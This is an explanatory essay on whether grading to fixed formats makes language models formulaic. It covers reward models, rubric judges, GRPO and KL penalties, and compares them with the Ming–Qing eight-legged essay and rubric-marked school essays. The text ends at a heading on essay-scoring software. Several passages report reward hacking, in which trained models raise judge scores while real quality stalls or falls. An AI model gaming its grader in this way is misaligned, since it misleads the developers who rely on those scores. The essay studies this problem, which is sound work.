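# Does grading to a fixed format make language models formulaic? Evidence from examination essays, reward models and rubrics

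## How graders shape what a language model learns to write

A language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. After this first stage of training, the model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. In much of this later training, the model generates answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be a person, a model that imitates human preferences, or a language model that works through a list of written criteria. The question is whether such scoring teaches a formulaic style, and perhaps formulaic reasoning, at the expense of substance.

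The RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), gives two replies to a user who asks how to sleep better. An early language model's reply is a single sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no caffeine late in the day and a quiet, dark bedroom. The modern-style reply has a stated goal, a numbered list for tonight, a bulleted list of daily habits and a one-line rule to remember. It also contains more advice, so a reader who prefers it may be responding to the extra content rather than the format. A cleaner comparison would present the same three recommendations once as a sentence and once as three bullets.

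Suppose a grader gives the bulleted version 0.5 more. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference a format-induced score gap: the score of an answer with its formatting minus the score of the same words in plain text. The 0.5 is made up for the arithmetic below, but real graders do respond to formatting. The six that Sun and colleagues mainly tested picked the correct answer only 34% to 54% of the time when the wrong one had the better formatting.

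### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is a model trained on comparisons between answers to give each answer a single score. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In the usual design the reward model is itself a language model, with a small extra layer that outputs one number after the last token. No annotator ever supplies that number, so developers need a rule that links scores to picks. They generally use one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

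P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

When two responses have equal scores, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers either one is one half. Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies the textbook that only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Lambert presents the formula as a useful approximation that worked in early systems and remained in use.

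In the sleep example, a gap of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 62%, so a reward model would show that gap if it exactly fitted annotators who chose the bulleted version 62 times in 100 when the content was equal. A mild habit of breaking ties in favor of bullets is enough to produce this. The data do not record why annotators chose a version, so a choice made for readability looks the same as one made because the list seemed more thorough.

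### From a rubric to a score

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare answers. A common prompt instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, explain its assessment and end with a verdict for answer A, answer B or a tie. Lambert reports that such judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on tests designed for reward models, but they cost less to set up, and developers use them widely in both training and evaluation.

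Developers can also give the judge a rubric, a list of written criteria that usually carry weights. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the general form of the resulting score: multiply the judge's score on each criterion by that criterion's weight, and add up the products. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a version with yes-or-no verdicts and a penalty for unwanted content:

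rubric reward = (weights of wanted items present + weights of unwanted items absent) / (sum of all weights)

All weights count as positive numbers here, so the reward lies between 0 and 1.

A rubric for the sleep question might award 3 points for a regular bedtime, 2 for avoiding late caffeine, 2 for a quiet, dark room, 1 for setting the advice out in clear steps and 1 for suggesting a doctor if the problem lasts. These are presence criteria, which an answer meets by including something. One absence criterion awards 1 point if the answer does not recommend sleeping pills. The plain sentence scores 8 points out of 10, for a reward of 0.8. The bulleted version with identical advice scores 9, for a reward of 0.9, and the extra point is for clear steps. A bulleted answer that mentions the doctor but omits caffeine gets 0.8, the same as the plain sentence with all three pieces of advice, because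 additive scoring lets easy points make up for a missed essential.

### From scores to habits

The simplest way to use a grader is best-of-n, which samples n answers from the model, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the model, but rejection sampling does, by training it to reproduce the selected answers. Suppose the model uses bullets in 20% of its answers to the sleep question and the answers differ in nothing else that the grader scores. A bulleted answer is then selected whenever the sample contains one, which happens 59% of the time with four samples and 89% with ten. Lambert gives 10 to 30 or more as typical for rejection sampling, and at 30 a plain answer would almost never be selected. In practice answers also differ in content, which weakens the effect, but the grader's small preference for bullets still decides between answers that would otherwise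 score nearly the same.

Reinforcement learning changes the model continuously. The language model in training is called the policy, and the same model before training is the starting model. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the policy generates a group of answers to one prompt, perhaps eight, and the grader scores each. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a measure of their spread. It then makes answers with positive results more probable and those with negative results less probable. Every token in an answer shares that answer's result, so the tokens that make the bullets get the same credit as the tokens about caffeine.

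Dividing by the spread can give a slight format preference as much effect as a strong one. If eight answers give the same advice, one bulleted and seven plain, the bulleted answer's result is about 2.6 whether the grader favours it by 0.5 or by 0.01, because the spread shrinks with the gap. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, lists the effect among GRPO's biases: groups in which nearly all answers score alike produce the largest adjustments. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops the division from its method because it amplifies noise in finely graded scores. When answers also differ in substance, the spread is wider and format counts for less. A format preference therefore has most influence on prompts that the policy already answers well.

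Developers hold the policy back with a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model's habits. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of new probability divided by old probability. Training then aims to maximise

average score − β × KL divergence

where β sets the price of change. The RLHF Book describes the trade-off: a large β keeps the policy near its starting point, and a small β leaves it freer to chase reward. The best possible policy under this objective has an exact form:

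new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof by writing the objective as a sum over all possible answers, requiring the probabilities to add up to one, and setting the derivative for each answer to zero. The logarithm of the new probability then equals the logarithm of the old one, plus the score divided by β, plus a constant that is the same for every answer. This result, which physicists call the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, is much older than language models. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists used the same form before language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

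In the sleep example, the starting model writes bullets 20% of the time, so the odds of a bulleted answer are 1 to 4. The formula multiplies those odds by exp(0.5/β).

| β | Multiplier on the odds | Share of bulleted answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.25 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 97% |

The grader's preference is the same in every row. At β = 0.25 the policy stops at 65% bullets because going on to 97% would add only 0.16 to the average score and 0.24 to the penalty. At β = 0.1 the penalty for the same change is smaller, so a preference that 62 in 100 annotators would share produces bullets nearly every time. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) write in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, in general, linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, and that at a β of 0.001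 the optimum amounts to a single solution.

Votes on Compar:IA, a French government site where users choose between two anonymous answers, suggest that realistic gaps are smaller than 0.5. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, fitted a Bradley–Terry model to 137,113 votes and found that one standard deviation more bold text went with 19.0% higher odds of winning, and one standard deviation more list items with 6.6% higher odds. In score units, those gaps are about 0.17 and 0.06. But at β = 0.1, a gap of 0.17 would still raise the share of answers with a habit from 20% to nearly 60%. These are only associations, and answers with more bold text may also have been better in ways the model did not measure.

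The formula describes an optimum, but a real training run may stop well short of it or move towards a different distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the second outcome. When the policy cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly and β is small, even a small advantage in reward outweighs closeness to the starting model, and training tends towards policies that produce very few distinct outputs.

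Reward hacking means raising the training score while the quality it is meant to measure stays flat or falls. Bullets can be a mild case. The move from 20% to 97% raises the score without improving any answer, unless readers find lists easier to use, in which case part of the gain is real. The damaging form appears with longer training. Lambert's *Lecture 9* describes a recurring pattern in which the training score keeps climbing while other measures of performance peak and then decline. This happens under best-of-n as well as under reinforcement learning.

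### Three claims that need different evidence

Complaints about formulaic models tend not to distinguish between a uniform style, a shortage of ideas or methods, and a decline in substance. A model could have any one of these problems without the others.

Testing the claim about style requires measuring variety before and after training, on the same prompts and with the same sampling settings. More bullets don't necessarily mean less variety. If 20% of answers to the sleep question use bullets, two random answers differ in format 32% of the time. At 65%, they differ 46% of the time, so the policy's format has become more varied even though it uses far more bullets. The style becomes uniform only near 97%, where two answers differ about 5% of the time. Comparing the model with people who answer the same prompts would also help, since almost anyone would answer some questions with a list.

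A model that loses variety in format does not necessarily lose ideas or methods. Under the formula for the optimum, two answers with equal scores keep the relative frequencies they had in the starting model, as GX-Chen and colleagues point out. If the starting model's bulleted answers cover the same range of advice as its plain ones, a policy at the optimum can switch to bullets and lose no advice. But if some ideas rarely appear in bullets, such as an argument that has to build over several paragraphs, they become rarer along with plain prose. To find out whether ideas have been lost, researchers have to sample many answers to one prompt, group them by meaning and count the groups. Counting different words would not measure this, because the same idea can be worded in many ways.

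Showing that substance has got worse requires a judgment of quality that is independent of the training score. Mahmoud and colleagues scored the policy's answers with the judge used in training and again with a panel of three strong models from different companies, which revealed where only the training judge gave credit. They also used rubric-free judging, in which judges compare whole answers without seeing the rubric, because a judge that applies a poor rubric faithfully still rewards the wrong things. In their study, even when the training judge was strong, judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the starting model. Independent judges can still share a bias towards formatting, so human experts or questions with checkable answers make a stronger test.

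Li and colleagues found that training with a reward model improved the judged quality of a model's answers but reduced the variety of its ideas, while the variety of its wording hardly changed. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with GRPO on 10,000 user prompts, using a reward model as the grader. Its win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark, judged by GPT-4o and corrected for answer length, rose from 31.9% to 48.7%. The number of distinct ideas it produced on NoveltyBench, which tests variety across repeated answers, fell from 5.28 to 2.08. Variety in four-word sequences went from 93.9% to 92.8%. A study that used only one of these measures would have missed part of this result. Comparing different models after training could also be misleading, because differences that existed beforehand could easily be mistaken for effects of the training. The larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct,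 for example, scored only 2.95 for distinct ideas before this training and 2.31 after it. Both models had already been tuned before the experiment, so neither starting score shows how varied a model's ideas are before any grading.

Preference training can also change a model's style with little visible effect on content. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert compares three pairs of models before and after preference training, on 16 shared prompts. The models tend to write a single block of prose before this training, and afterward they keep the same facts but put a definition first and add headers and numbered lists, which Lambert considers easier to read. This is one expert's reading of a small sample, and it is evidence about style more than about the range of ideas.

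### Why graders use fixed formats

People who design marking schemes have good reasons to fix the criteria in advance. When every answer to a question is marked against the same criteria, they can compare two scores and trace a disagreement between two markers to a particular item. Fixed criteria also make marking faster. One of Mahmoud and colleagues' training sets had 12,519 medical prompts, and the policy went through it five times, producing more than 62,000 groups of answers to mark. A panel of doctors could not mark that many carefully in the time a training run allows.

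Developers can also inspect a written rubric. Shan and Shao list interpretability and controllability among the main reasons for using rubrics, because a developer can read why an answer scored well and can edit a line to change what training rewards. An overall impression offers neither, and it leaves more room for a marker's personal preferences, such as a fondness for bullets. In the sleep example, deleting the item about clear steps would give the sentence and the list equal scores if the judge applied the remaining items faithfully. Fixed criteria can therefore reduce format bias, but they produce formulaic answers when the rubric itself rewards a layout or when one format makes it easiest to meet every item.

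Some of the style that graders reward is useful in itself. Lambert argues that style is closely tied to the information it conveys, and Zilinskas and colleagues caution that a longer answer may win votes because it is more complete. Human examiners made a similar trade-off long before language models existed. The most famous example is the eight-legged essay of the Ming and Qing civil service examinations, which required every candidate to write paired parallel sections.

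## The eight-legged essay and what historians make of it

From the Sui dynasty (581–618) until 1905, Chinese governments recruited officials through written examinations. Under the Ming (1368–1644) and the Qing (1644–1911), candidates sat the first examinations in their home county, and those who passed went on to a provincial capital and then to Beijing. The essays that counted most explained a short passage from the Confucian classics. For a little over four centuries, candidates had to write them in a set form, the *baguwen* or eight-legged essay. Its critics hold that because examiners rewarded the form, they got essays that followed it but had little else to offer. Its defenders answer that the critics blame the form for the content the government required.

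### When the form began

Dates given for the start of the eight-legged essay range over four centuries. Kirkpatrick and Xu (2012), in *The Ba Gu Wen*, trace it to Wang Anshi (1021–1086), a reforming minister of the Song dynasty, but say that explicit rules came only with the Ming. They also say it was used in the examinations for some 1,000 years, which is too long even on their own dating, because fewer than 900 years separate Wang's birth from the end of the examinations. Lederman (1988), in *Why Test?*, follows a history by Fairbank, Reischauer and Craig in giving 1487 as the year the form was adopted. The seventeenth-century scholar Gu Yanwu also wrote that the parts were fixed in the fifteenth century, and the name "eight-legged" first appears at about that time.

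These dates are compatible if the eight-legged essay descended from Wang's kind of essay, on the meaning of a classical passage, and Ming officials codified its layout in the 1480s. Counting from then, the form was compulsory for a little over 400 years, apart from a few years in the 1660s, until the court banned it in 1901. The later starting date matters for any claim about cause and effect because the Mongol government had already tied the examinations to one orthodox reading of the classics in the 1310s, long before candidates had to write in paired legs.

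### The parts of the essay

Kirkpatrick and Xu, who follow the scholar Zhu Binjie, list nine parts.

| Part | What the writer did | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the topic | Introduced the theme in two sentences | Free prose |
| Carrying the topic forward | Clarified it in three to five sentences | Free prose |
| Elaborating | Began the discussion proper, in a few sentences or more than ten | Free prose |
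| Revealing the topic (optional) | Clarified a long set passage in one to five sentences | Free prose |
| Opening legs | Started the argument | Matched pairs |
| Middle legs | Developed its central points | Matched pairs |
| Latter legs | Took up what the middle legs had left out | Matched pairs |
| Concluding legs (optional) | Returned to the theme and tied up loose ends | Matched pairs |
| Conclusion | Closed the essay | Free prose |

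A leg is one half of a matched pair. The writer makes a point in one or more sentences, then writes a counterpart with the same grammar and rhythm. Four pairs make eight legs. In *The Exam that Broke Society*, the economist Yasheng Huang (2023) instead treats each of eight sections as a leg, and reports between six and twelve paired sentences. Practice seems to have been looser, since Kirkpatrick and Xu note that writers could leave out the last pair and that some essays had twenty legs.

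The rules on content were tighter. The topic came from the Confucian canon, and the candidate had to follow the interpretation of two Song philosophers, Cheng Yi and Zhu Xi. The historian Benjamin Elman writes in *Classical Reasoning in Late Imperial Chinese Civil Examination Essays* that, by convention, candidates also wrote as if they were speaking for the sage who had composed the passage, using the exclamations that people associated with ancient speech. Some Qing scholars thought this resembled writing a part in a play. The essay had to fit into about 500 characters in the late Ming and just over 700 by the middle of the Qing.

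### The prize essay of 1529

Tang Shunzhi took first place in the examination of 1529 with the help of an essay on a passage from the Confucian philosopher Mencius. Kirkpatrick and Xu reprint the essay in Andrew Lo's translation. In the passage, Yang Zi teaches egoism, Mo Zi teaches that people should love everyone without distinction, and Zi Mo looks for a position between them. Mencius thought that holding to the middle was closer to being right, but that without "the proper measure" it was no better than holding to an extreme.

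Tang therefore had the answer before he started. He could not conclude that Zi Mo was right, or that Mencius had been unfair to Mo Zi. He still had a real question to answer, but only one: he had to explain why a midpoint between two errors should itself be an error.

His two opening sentences state the thesis that Zi Mo wanted to correct other people's deviation and did not notice that he had fallen into one himself. By convention he avoids the full names here. The next part defines the middle as "not deviant" and the proper measure as its correct application. The third part introduces the Confucian doctrine that the Way is one principle with many manifestations, so anyone who clings to a single position has lost it.

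In the opening legs, Tang speaks for Zi Mo. Zi Mo cannot bear to cut himself off from others as Yang Zi does, so he merely stops short of loving everybody. He has no time to sacrifice himself as Mo Zi does, so he merely stops short of egoism. A second pair gives this opposing case a fair hearing by granting that it looks like progress towards benevolence on one side and righteousness on the other. Tang then makes his main claim, in unpaired prose, that it is a mistake to look for the middle between Yang Zi and Mo Zi.

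Tang gives the reason in the middle legs. A person who knows only that egoism is wrong will think anyone working to perfect himself is close to egoism, and will not dare do the same. Likewise, a person who knows only that indiscriminate love is wrong will hold back from working to perfect the whole empire. A fixed midpoint thus rules out good conduct on both sides. The set passage contains the verdict but not this argument. Tang may have taken the idea from the orthodox commentaries, which he had to follow, but he still had to develop it into an argument.

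The latter legs are weaker. In the first, Zi Mo "saw a fixed position not an open passage," and in the second he "saw tracks and not transformations." These are nearly the same remark, and the second seems to be there because the format requires a pair. The concluding legs are stronger and draw a good contrast between how easy it is to see that Yang Zi and Mo Zi each held an extreme and how hard it is to see that the man in the middle did too. The essay ends with a one-sentence observation that without Mencius most people would have thought Zi Mo was at one with the Way.

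The pairing helped Tang because his topic had two sides, and each claim about Yang Zi could be checked against one about Mo Zi. A topic with one side, or several, would have suited the form less well. Because this essay won, it is evidence of what a very good writer could do with the form, but an average candidate may have written four pairs like the latter legs.

### How examiners marked, and how many papers they had

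The marking procedure had safeguards similar to those modern examination boards use. According to Lederman, clerks in a copying bureau, which the Song government had set up in 1015, copied out every paper in their own handwriting. Two readers marked the copy independently, and a third received their sealed grades and reconciled them. Historians disagree about whether the copying was meant to stop handwriting from affecting the grade or to hide who had written the paper.

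The growing number of candidates strained this system. Elman (2014), in *Late Traditional Chinese Civilization in Motion, 1400–1900*, estimates that around 1500 some 1.5 million men sat the county examinations every two years. About 75,000 of them went on to the provincial round and 6,000 to Beijing. By 1850 the number at the county level had tripled to 4.5 million and the number at the provincial level had doubled. Elman (2005), in *中华帝国后期的科举制度*, reports that in the eighteenth century more than 17,000 candidates attended each provincial examination in Nanjing alone.

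Elman's *清代科举与经学的关系*, another article in Chinese on the Qing examinations, lists what each candidate had to write. In the first session he wrote three essays on the Four Books, the core of the syllabus, and four on one of the Five Classics. In the second he wrote a discourse, official documents and legal judgments, and in the third he answered five policy questions. If all 17,000 candidates at Nanjing completed the first session under those rules, the examiners received 119,000 essays from that session alone.

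With a set form, markers know where to look. They can tell from the first two sentences whether the candidate has understood the passage, spot a broken pair at a glance, and compare two essays on one topic section by section. Elman calls the form a "grid" that helped examiners grade more efficiently. He says the poetry question, which the government restored in 1756, also helped them do this because its formal rules were also strict. Huang similarly says that having only one approved doctrinal interpretation gave examiners a clear baseline for comparing papers.

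Faster marking did not make the results reliable. In Elman's judgment, examiners eventually "could not take the time to read each individual essay carefully," and the final rankings, even for the eight-legged essay, were "very haphazard." This is hard to reconcile with his other account, in which examiners scrutinised the Four Books essays and used the later sessions mostly to confirm the order they had already settled on. Perhaps they had little time and spent most of it on those essays. Neither account includes figures on how often two readers agreed, so "haphazard" is a historian's impression rather than a measurement. If he is right, candidates may have played safe because a hurried marker could easily miss a subtle argument but would notice a faulty pair of parallel passages.

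### The case against the form

Gu Yanwu (1613–1682) was the most famous critic to have lived under the system. In his *Record of Daily Knowledge* he judged the eight-legged essay as harmful as the burning of the books, the First Emperor's attack on learning in the third century BCE. In the surrounding passage he mostly complains about cramming. Each classic yielded only a few dozen likely topics, so rich families paid well-known scholars to write an essay on each, and their sons memorised the set and copied out whichever one came up. This was a serious flaw, but it came from predictable questions rather than the essay's format, since families could have bought and memorised essays in free prose just as easily.

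Others in the period had different complaints. Gu's contemporary Wu Qiao thought that people wore themselves out on the essay and wrote poetry with whatever energy they had left. The Qianlong emperor, who reigned from 1736 to 1796, complained that he could not understand many of the candidates' essays. Being hard to understand is a different fault from having nothing to say, though the two often go together.

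Writers after the fall of the empire were harsher. Kirkpatrick and Xu quote Zhu Zicui, who said the essays "always comprised fawning and empty flattery" because people wrote them to get a salary and the rules had become rigid. Chen Shou-yi wrote that the form had no place in China's intellectual history "except as a glaring example of demerit." David Pollard reported that the word *baguwen* had come to mean "saying nothing at great length and with tiresome posturing." Lederman quotes Fairbank and his co-authors, who mention a later charge that the form imposed "a tyranny of literary structures over thought."

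These verdicts are about different things. Pollard describes a style, and Fairbank's phrase concerns thinking. Zhu mainly attacks motives and politics, though he also wrote that the ruling classes used the form "to encage the intellectuals." A tiresome style doesn't necessarily limit what its users think, and writers can flatter an emperor in any format. The verdicts, as quoted, do not rest on a comparison with essays that similar men wrote under other rules.

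Huang offers the fullest causal argument. He quotes the historian Ch'ien Mu, who called the eight-legged essay "the greatest destroyer of human talent," and attributes the destruction to the scale of the examinations. To examine so many people, the state had to standardise the test, which meant removing examiners' judgment and candidates' freedom in how they wrote. Boys began memorising at three to five years old and eventually faced some 400,000 characters, which left little energy for new ideas. Success led only into government, so the state drew talent away from commerce, religion and independent scholarship. Huang holds that Chinese technology began to stagnate as the examinations became dominant.

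Huang's argument depends very little on the eight-legged essay's paired structure. Without the form, his account would still include memorisation, a single career ladder and approved doctrine, and he dates the narrowing of the syllabus to the Song and Yuan dynasties, before the form was codified. The historical claim is also contestable. A reviewer for the Taipei Times (2024) called the book behind Huang's essay ambitious, "if sometimes overly so," in its account of the past. Elman stresses that about 95% of candidates never became officials. Although the examinations had taken years of their time, many went on to work as doctors, teachers, printers and merchants, and some became astronomers and mathematicians.

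### The defence

Elman's main example is an essay by Wang Ao (1450–1524), which generations of candidates copied out and studied. The topic is a line from the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius and his disciples: when the people have enough, how can the ruler alone have too little? Wang argues against raising taxes. Grain that stays in the villages is still available to the ruler, so the ruler has no need to hoard it in a treasury, and a prosperous people will make up any shortfall in an emergency. The legs repeat this argument in balanced clauses, and Elman himself calls the commitment to parallelism "exaggerated." But he thinks the repetition was useful because it kept putting before the ruler an idea that runs against his instincts. Elman compares Wang's use of the form in a second essay, on friendship and study, to a musician playing a required score.

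The tax essay shows that a candidate could criticise policy in eight-legged prose, but only within narrow limits. Wang was explaining a text that already favoured low taxes, and he wrote in the voice of You Ruo, a disciple of Confucius who had given a duke the same advice. A candidate who wanted to argue for higher taxes would have had trouble with the topic, whatever layout he used.

Kirkpatrick and Xu survey several Chinese scholars who also want the *baguwen* to be judged more fairly. Qi Gong argues that it is only a form of writing, so it cannot be good or evil in itself, and he is scathing about critics who do not know that it is a genre. Jin Kemu regrets that so few people have ever seen an example, and thinks it deserves scientific study. Tian Qilin, whose book contains scores of essays from different periods, points out that many politicians, philosophers and scientists came through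 the examination system.

Tian's observation counts against the critics' strongest claims, because China would not have had such distinguished men if the form destroyed the talent of everyone who practised it. But nearly every ambitious, educated man had to write these essays, so many distinguished men were bound to have written them. We therefore can't tell from their success whether the training helped, hurt or made no difference. Qi's point is sound but incomplete, because a form that is neutral in itself may still do harm once careers depend on it.

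In *痛打“时文鬼”*, an article on how people have remembered the examinations, Yang Nianqun (2017) blames reformers for part of the system's bad reputation. He argues that, from the late Qing onwards, they demonised the whole system by treating it as if it were the eight-legged essay. He also argues that the policy questions tested whether candidates could deal with practical problems. Other work on those questions gives this claim mixed support.

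### The suspension of the 1660s

The government once dropped the requirement to write in eight legs but kept the examinations. It did so under the regents, led by Oboi, who ruled for the Kangxi emperor after he came to the throne as a child in 1661. Kirkpatrick and Xu, who draw on Elman, report that scholars who had spent their careers mastering the form resented the change so much that the government reversed it a few years later. The *Draft History of Qing*, which historians compiled after the dynasty fell, dates the order to 1663 and the restoration to 1668, and records only two sittings in between.

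The regents changed the exam questions as well as the essay form. According to the *Draft History*, they moved the five policy questions into the first session and dropped the essays on the classics, and in 1665 an official protested that people would stop studying the sages. A difference between the essays of 1661 and those of 1664 might therefore come from freer prose or from a different kind of question. If the regents had changed only the form, this would have been close to an experiment, because the candidates, syllabus and careers would have stayed the same.

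Two sittings were also too few for a real test, which would need a generation of students who had never learned the form. The candidates had practised paired legs since boyhood, and their examiners had won their own posts that way, so old habits probably survived the order. Historians could still learn something from these years by giving readers surviving papers from before, during and after the suspension, without the dates, and asking them to judge the arguments. The episode does document resistance to the change. Men who had spent years learning the format had a strong interest in keeping it, whether or not it picked good officials.

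### The ban of 1901 and the end of the examinations in 1905

An edict of 29 August 1901 banned eight-legged prose from all the examination papers, four years before the examinations themselves ended. The edict, quoted in *科举余韵双甲子* (2024) in the Shanghai magazine *Xinmin Weekly* (新民周刊), also required candidates to deal concretely with their subject in the policy and discourse papers, and not to carry on "as before" with empty padding and plagiarism. Those papers were separate genres from the eight-legged essay, so the court was complaining of padding in answers that the form had not governed.

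The new rules changed too much at once to test the effect of dropping the eight-legged format. Han Ce (2021), in *科举改制与诏开进士馆的缘起*, a study of the reform, lists among the changes the end of the eight-legged essay, the removal of the set poem, a switch to discourses, policy questions and plainer essays on the classics, and the end of recopying. The subjects changed as well. By 1904 candidates had to discuss how Western powers pursued their own interests in the name of preserving another country's territory, and how Japan had grown stronger by hiring foreigners. If those answers seemed fresher than the old essays, the new questions could be the reason as easily as the new format.

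There was also little time to see results, since only two metropolitan examinations, in 1903 and 1904, took place under the new rules. Li Lin, who analyzes both in *從經史八股到政藝策論*, notes that the government held them in Henan because the examination compound in Beijing had been destroyed during the Boxer conflict. In 1905 the government abolished the examinations altogether. Elman connects the decision with the Russo-Japanese War, fought on Chinese soil, and with petitions from officials who saw the examinations as the chief obstacle to new schools. The court had already dropped the eight-legged essay by then, so abolition was a judgment on the examination system and its place in education, and is little evidence about the essay form.

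### Form, doctrine, memorisation and careers

The best available comparison is with other questions in the same examinations, which the same men answered with the same careers at stake but without having to use the eight-legged form. Chung (1966) found that the policy questions had been repetitive since the Han dynasty, which ended in the third century, and that examiners struggled to think of new ones. Candidates recited model answers about government in general, and an answer on flood prevention might contain no technical detail about floods. Wu Jingjie (2020), in *明清時代的判語考試與法律知識*, reports fixed patterns in the legal judgments that candidates had to write. Actual answers resembled the published models and each other, and the government dropped the exercise in 1756.

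So repeated questions, published models and a valuable prize were apparently enough to make candidates write formulaic answers without the eight-legged form. But if examiners used the later sessions mainly to confirm a ranking, candidates had little reason to do more there than recite, and their answers don't show whether the essays on the Four Books would have been any less stale in free prose. The policy papers were not all routine, either. Elman finds that from the early fifteenth century they often reflected an interest in astrology, the calendar, mathematical harmonics and natural anomalies, which gives some support to Yang's more favourable view.

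Doctrine limited what candidates could say, whatever the form of the essay, and in one case political pressure changed the form itself. In 1543 examiners and officials in Shandong province argued over the conclusion of an eight-legged essay, which contained veiled criticism of the throne. Elman reports that writers afterwards moved away from rhetorical endings. The conclusion had been one of the parts in free prose, where writers could speak more openly. In this case the essay became more uniform because writers feared giving offence, not because of the rules about paired legs.

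Memorisation is also older than the eight-legged essay. Song candidates had to complete ten passages of the *Analects* from memory, given a few words of each, which required no composition. The eight-legged essay did require some, and Tang Shunzhi could not have written his middle legs just by recalling the *Analects* or *Mencius*. But printers began selling collections of successful essays, with official encouragement from 1587 onwards, and candidates could then memorise those too.

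The stakes were high enough that men kept taking the examinations for decades. Among 11,706 Ming candidates for whom Huang has data, the average age at passing the final stage was 32. Gui Youguang failed the provincial examination six times before passing it in 1540, and he was 59 when he got the highest degree. The novelist Pu Songling (1640–1715), who failed repeatedly, described a rejected candidate who swears to take up a spear against the next person who brings him prose full of "moreover" and "it has been said." Eventually his anger cools, his fingers itch, and he starts preparing again. Pu was writing satire, but readers evidently knew the stock phrases well enough to laugh at them.

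The effect of the form itself is hard to isolate and probably smaller than its reputation suggests. The form produced redundancy, as the latter legs of the 1529 essay illustrate, and it favoured subjects that divide neatly in two. Yet the quality of the essays seems to have varied a good deal while the basic rules stayed the same. Literary historians describe the form as growing stiff by about 1500 and then recovering when Tang, Gui and others brought techniques from older prose into it. A fixed layout alone cannot explain both the stiffness and the recovery.

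Rewarding one kind of writing also did not drive out the others. The examinations included no poetry from 1370 to 1756, but educated men kept writing it for each other, though Wu Qiao thought it suffered. Elman adds in *清代前中期士人的社会角色*, a chapter on the early and middle Qing, that important intellectual movements of the period had no connection with the examinations. People who had trained for years in the eight-legged essay could write differently when nobody was marking them, and they had reason to because they had audiences outside the examination hall.

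Tang and Wang show that a writer could make an argument within the form, and the policy papers and legal judgments show that candidates could be formulaic without it. The historical record doesn't show how much the form limited an ordinary candidate, because the essays that printers reproduced and critics discuss are mostly successful ones, every serious candidate learned the same rules, and the examiners who ranked the essays had come up through the same system. To measure the effect, a historian would need similar candidates writing on the same topics for the same prize, with and without the form, and readers who judged the arguments without knowing which rules applied. No Chinese government ever arranged such a comparison. Researchers who study modern school marking can at least collect weak essays along with strong ones and give the same essay to more than one marker.

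## School essays marked by rubric or by machine

When researchers first gave the same school essays to several teachers, the marks depended heavily on who gave them. Hillocks (2006), in *Research in Writing, Secondary School, 1984-2003*, recalls early studies in which most papers received every possible mark from at least one teacher. Some teachers cared most about grammar and spelling, others about organisation, style or content. Examiners responded with rubrics and later with scoring software, and both made marks much more consistent. Critics say schools then began to teach a formula.

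### From impressions to rubrics

Complaints about uniform exam answers are older than the modern rubric. *You Can't Write That on the Test*, a chapter on the history of English examinations, describes an 1858 Cambridge paper for school-leavers that asked for an essay on the queens and children of Henry VIII, in order. Later in the century, Cambridge's history examiners complained that answers, "even when accurate, showed a general uniformity of expression." Questions that asked for facts in a set order probably encouraged this uniformity.

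Examiners also tried early on to set a common standard. Lederman describes the "Scale Book" that George Fisher, an English clergyman, compiled in 1864 from samples of school work ranked from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Markers graded each new piece by finding the sample closest to it. Multiple-choice tests, which spread in the United States after the First World War, removed disagreement between readers but required no writing. Essays returned in the 1970s. In a summary of Kathleen Yancey's history of the field, jilaniwarsi (2017) presents these changes as a contest between reliability (consistent scores) and validity (measuring the intended skill).

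In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Perelman explains that American testers got readers to agree on essay scores by setting a single question, giving readers a rubric and severely limiting the writing time. Of these measures, only the rubric changed how readers marked. The single question and the time limit changed the essays themselves, and probably made them more alike.

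Hillocks distinguishes three kinds of scale, all of which can produce high agreement. A holistic scale gives one mark for the whole essay, guided by short descriptions and sample papers. A primary trait scale covers a chosen feature, such as the use of evidence. An analytic scale gives separate marks for several features and adds them up, as Illinois did in 1994 for organisation, elaboration, mechanics and other traits. Analytic marking gives a pupil more information, but takes longer and costs more. Holistic marking is cheap enough for a whole state to test real writing, but it produces little more than a rank order.

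Elbow (2006), in *Do we need a single standard of value for institutional assessment?*, objects to any single set of criteria. He argues, for example, that a rule that good essays open with an overview excludes many that good readers find excellent. He adds that people who read essays in stacks of 25 tend to compare each one with a mental template, while ordinary readers want to learn something or enjoy themselves. If he is right, some of the pressure towards uniformity comes from marking in bulk and would remain even without a rubric.

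### Ellis Page's essay-scoring program

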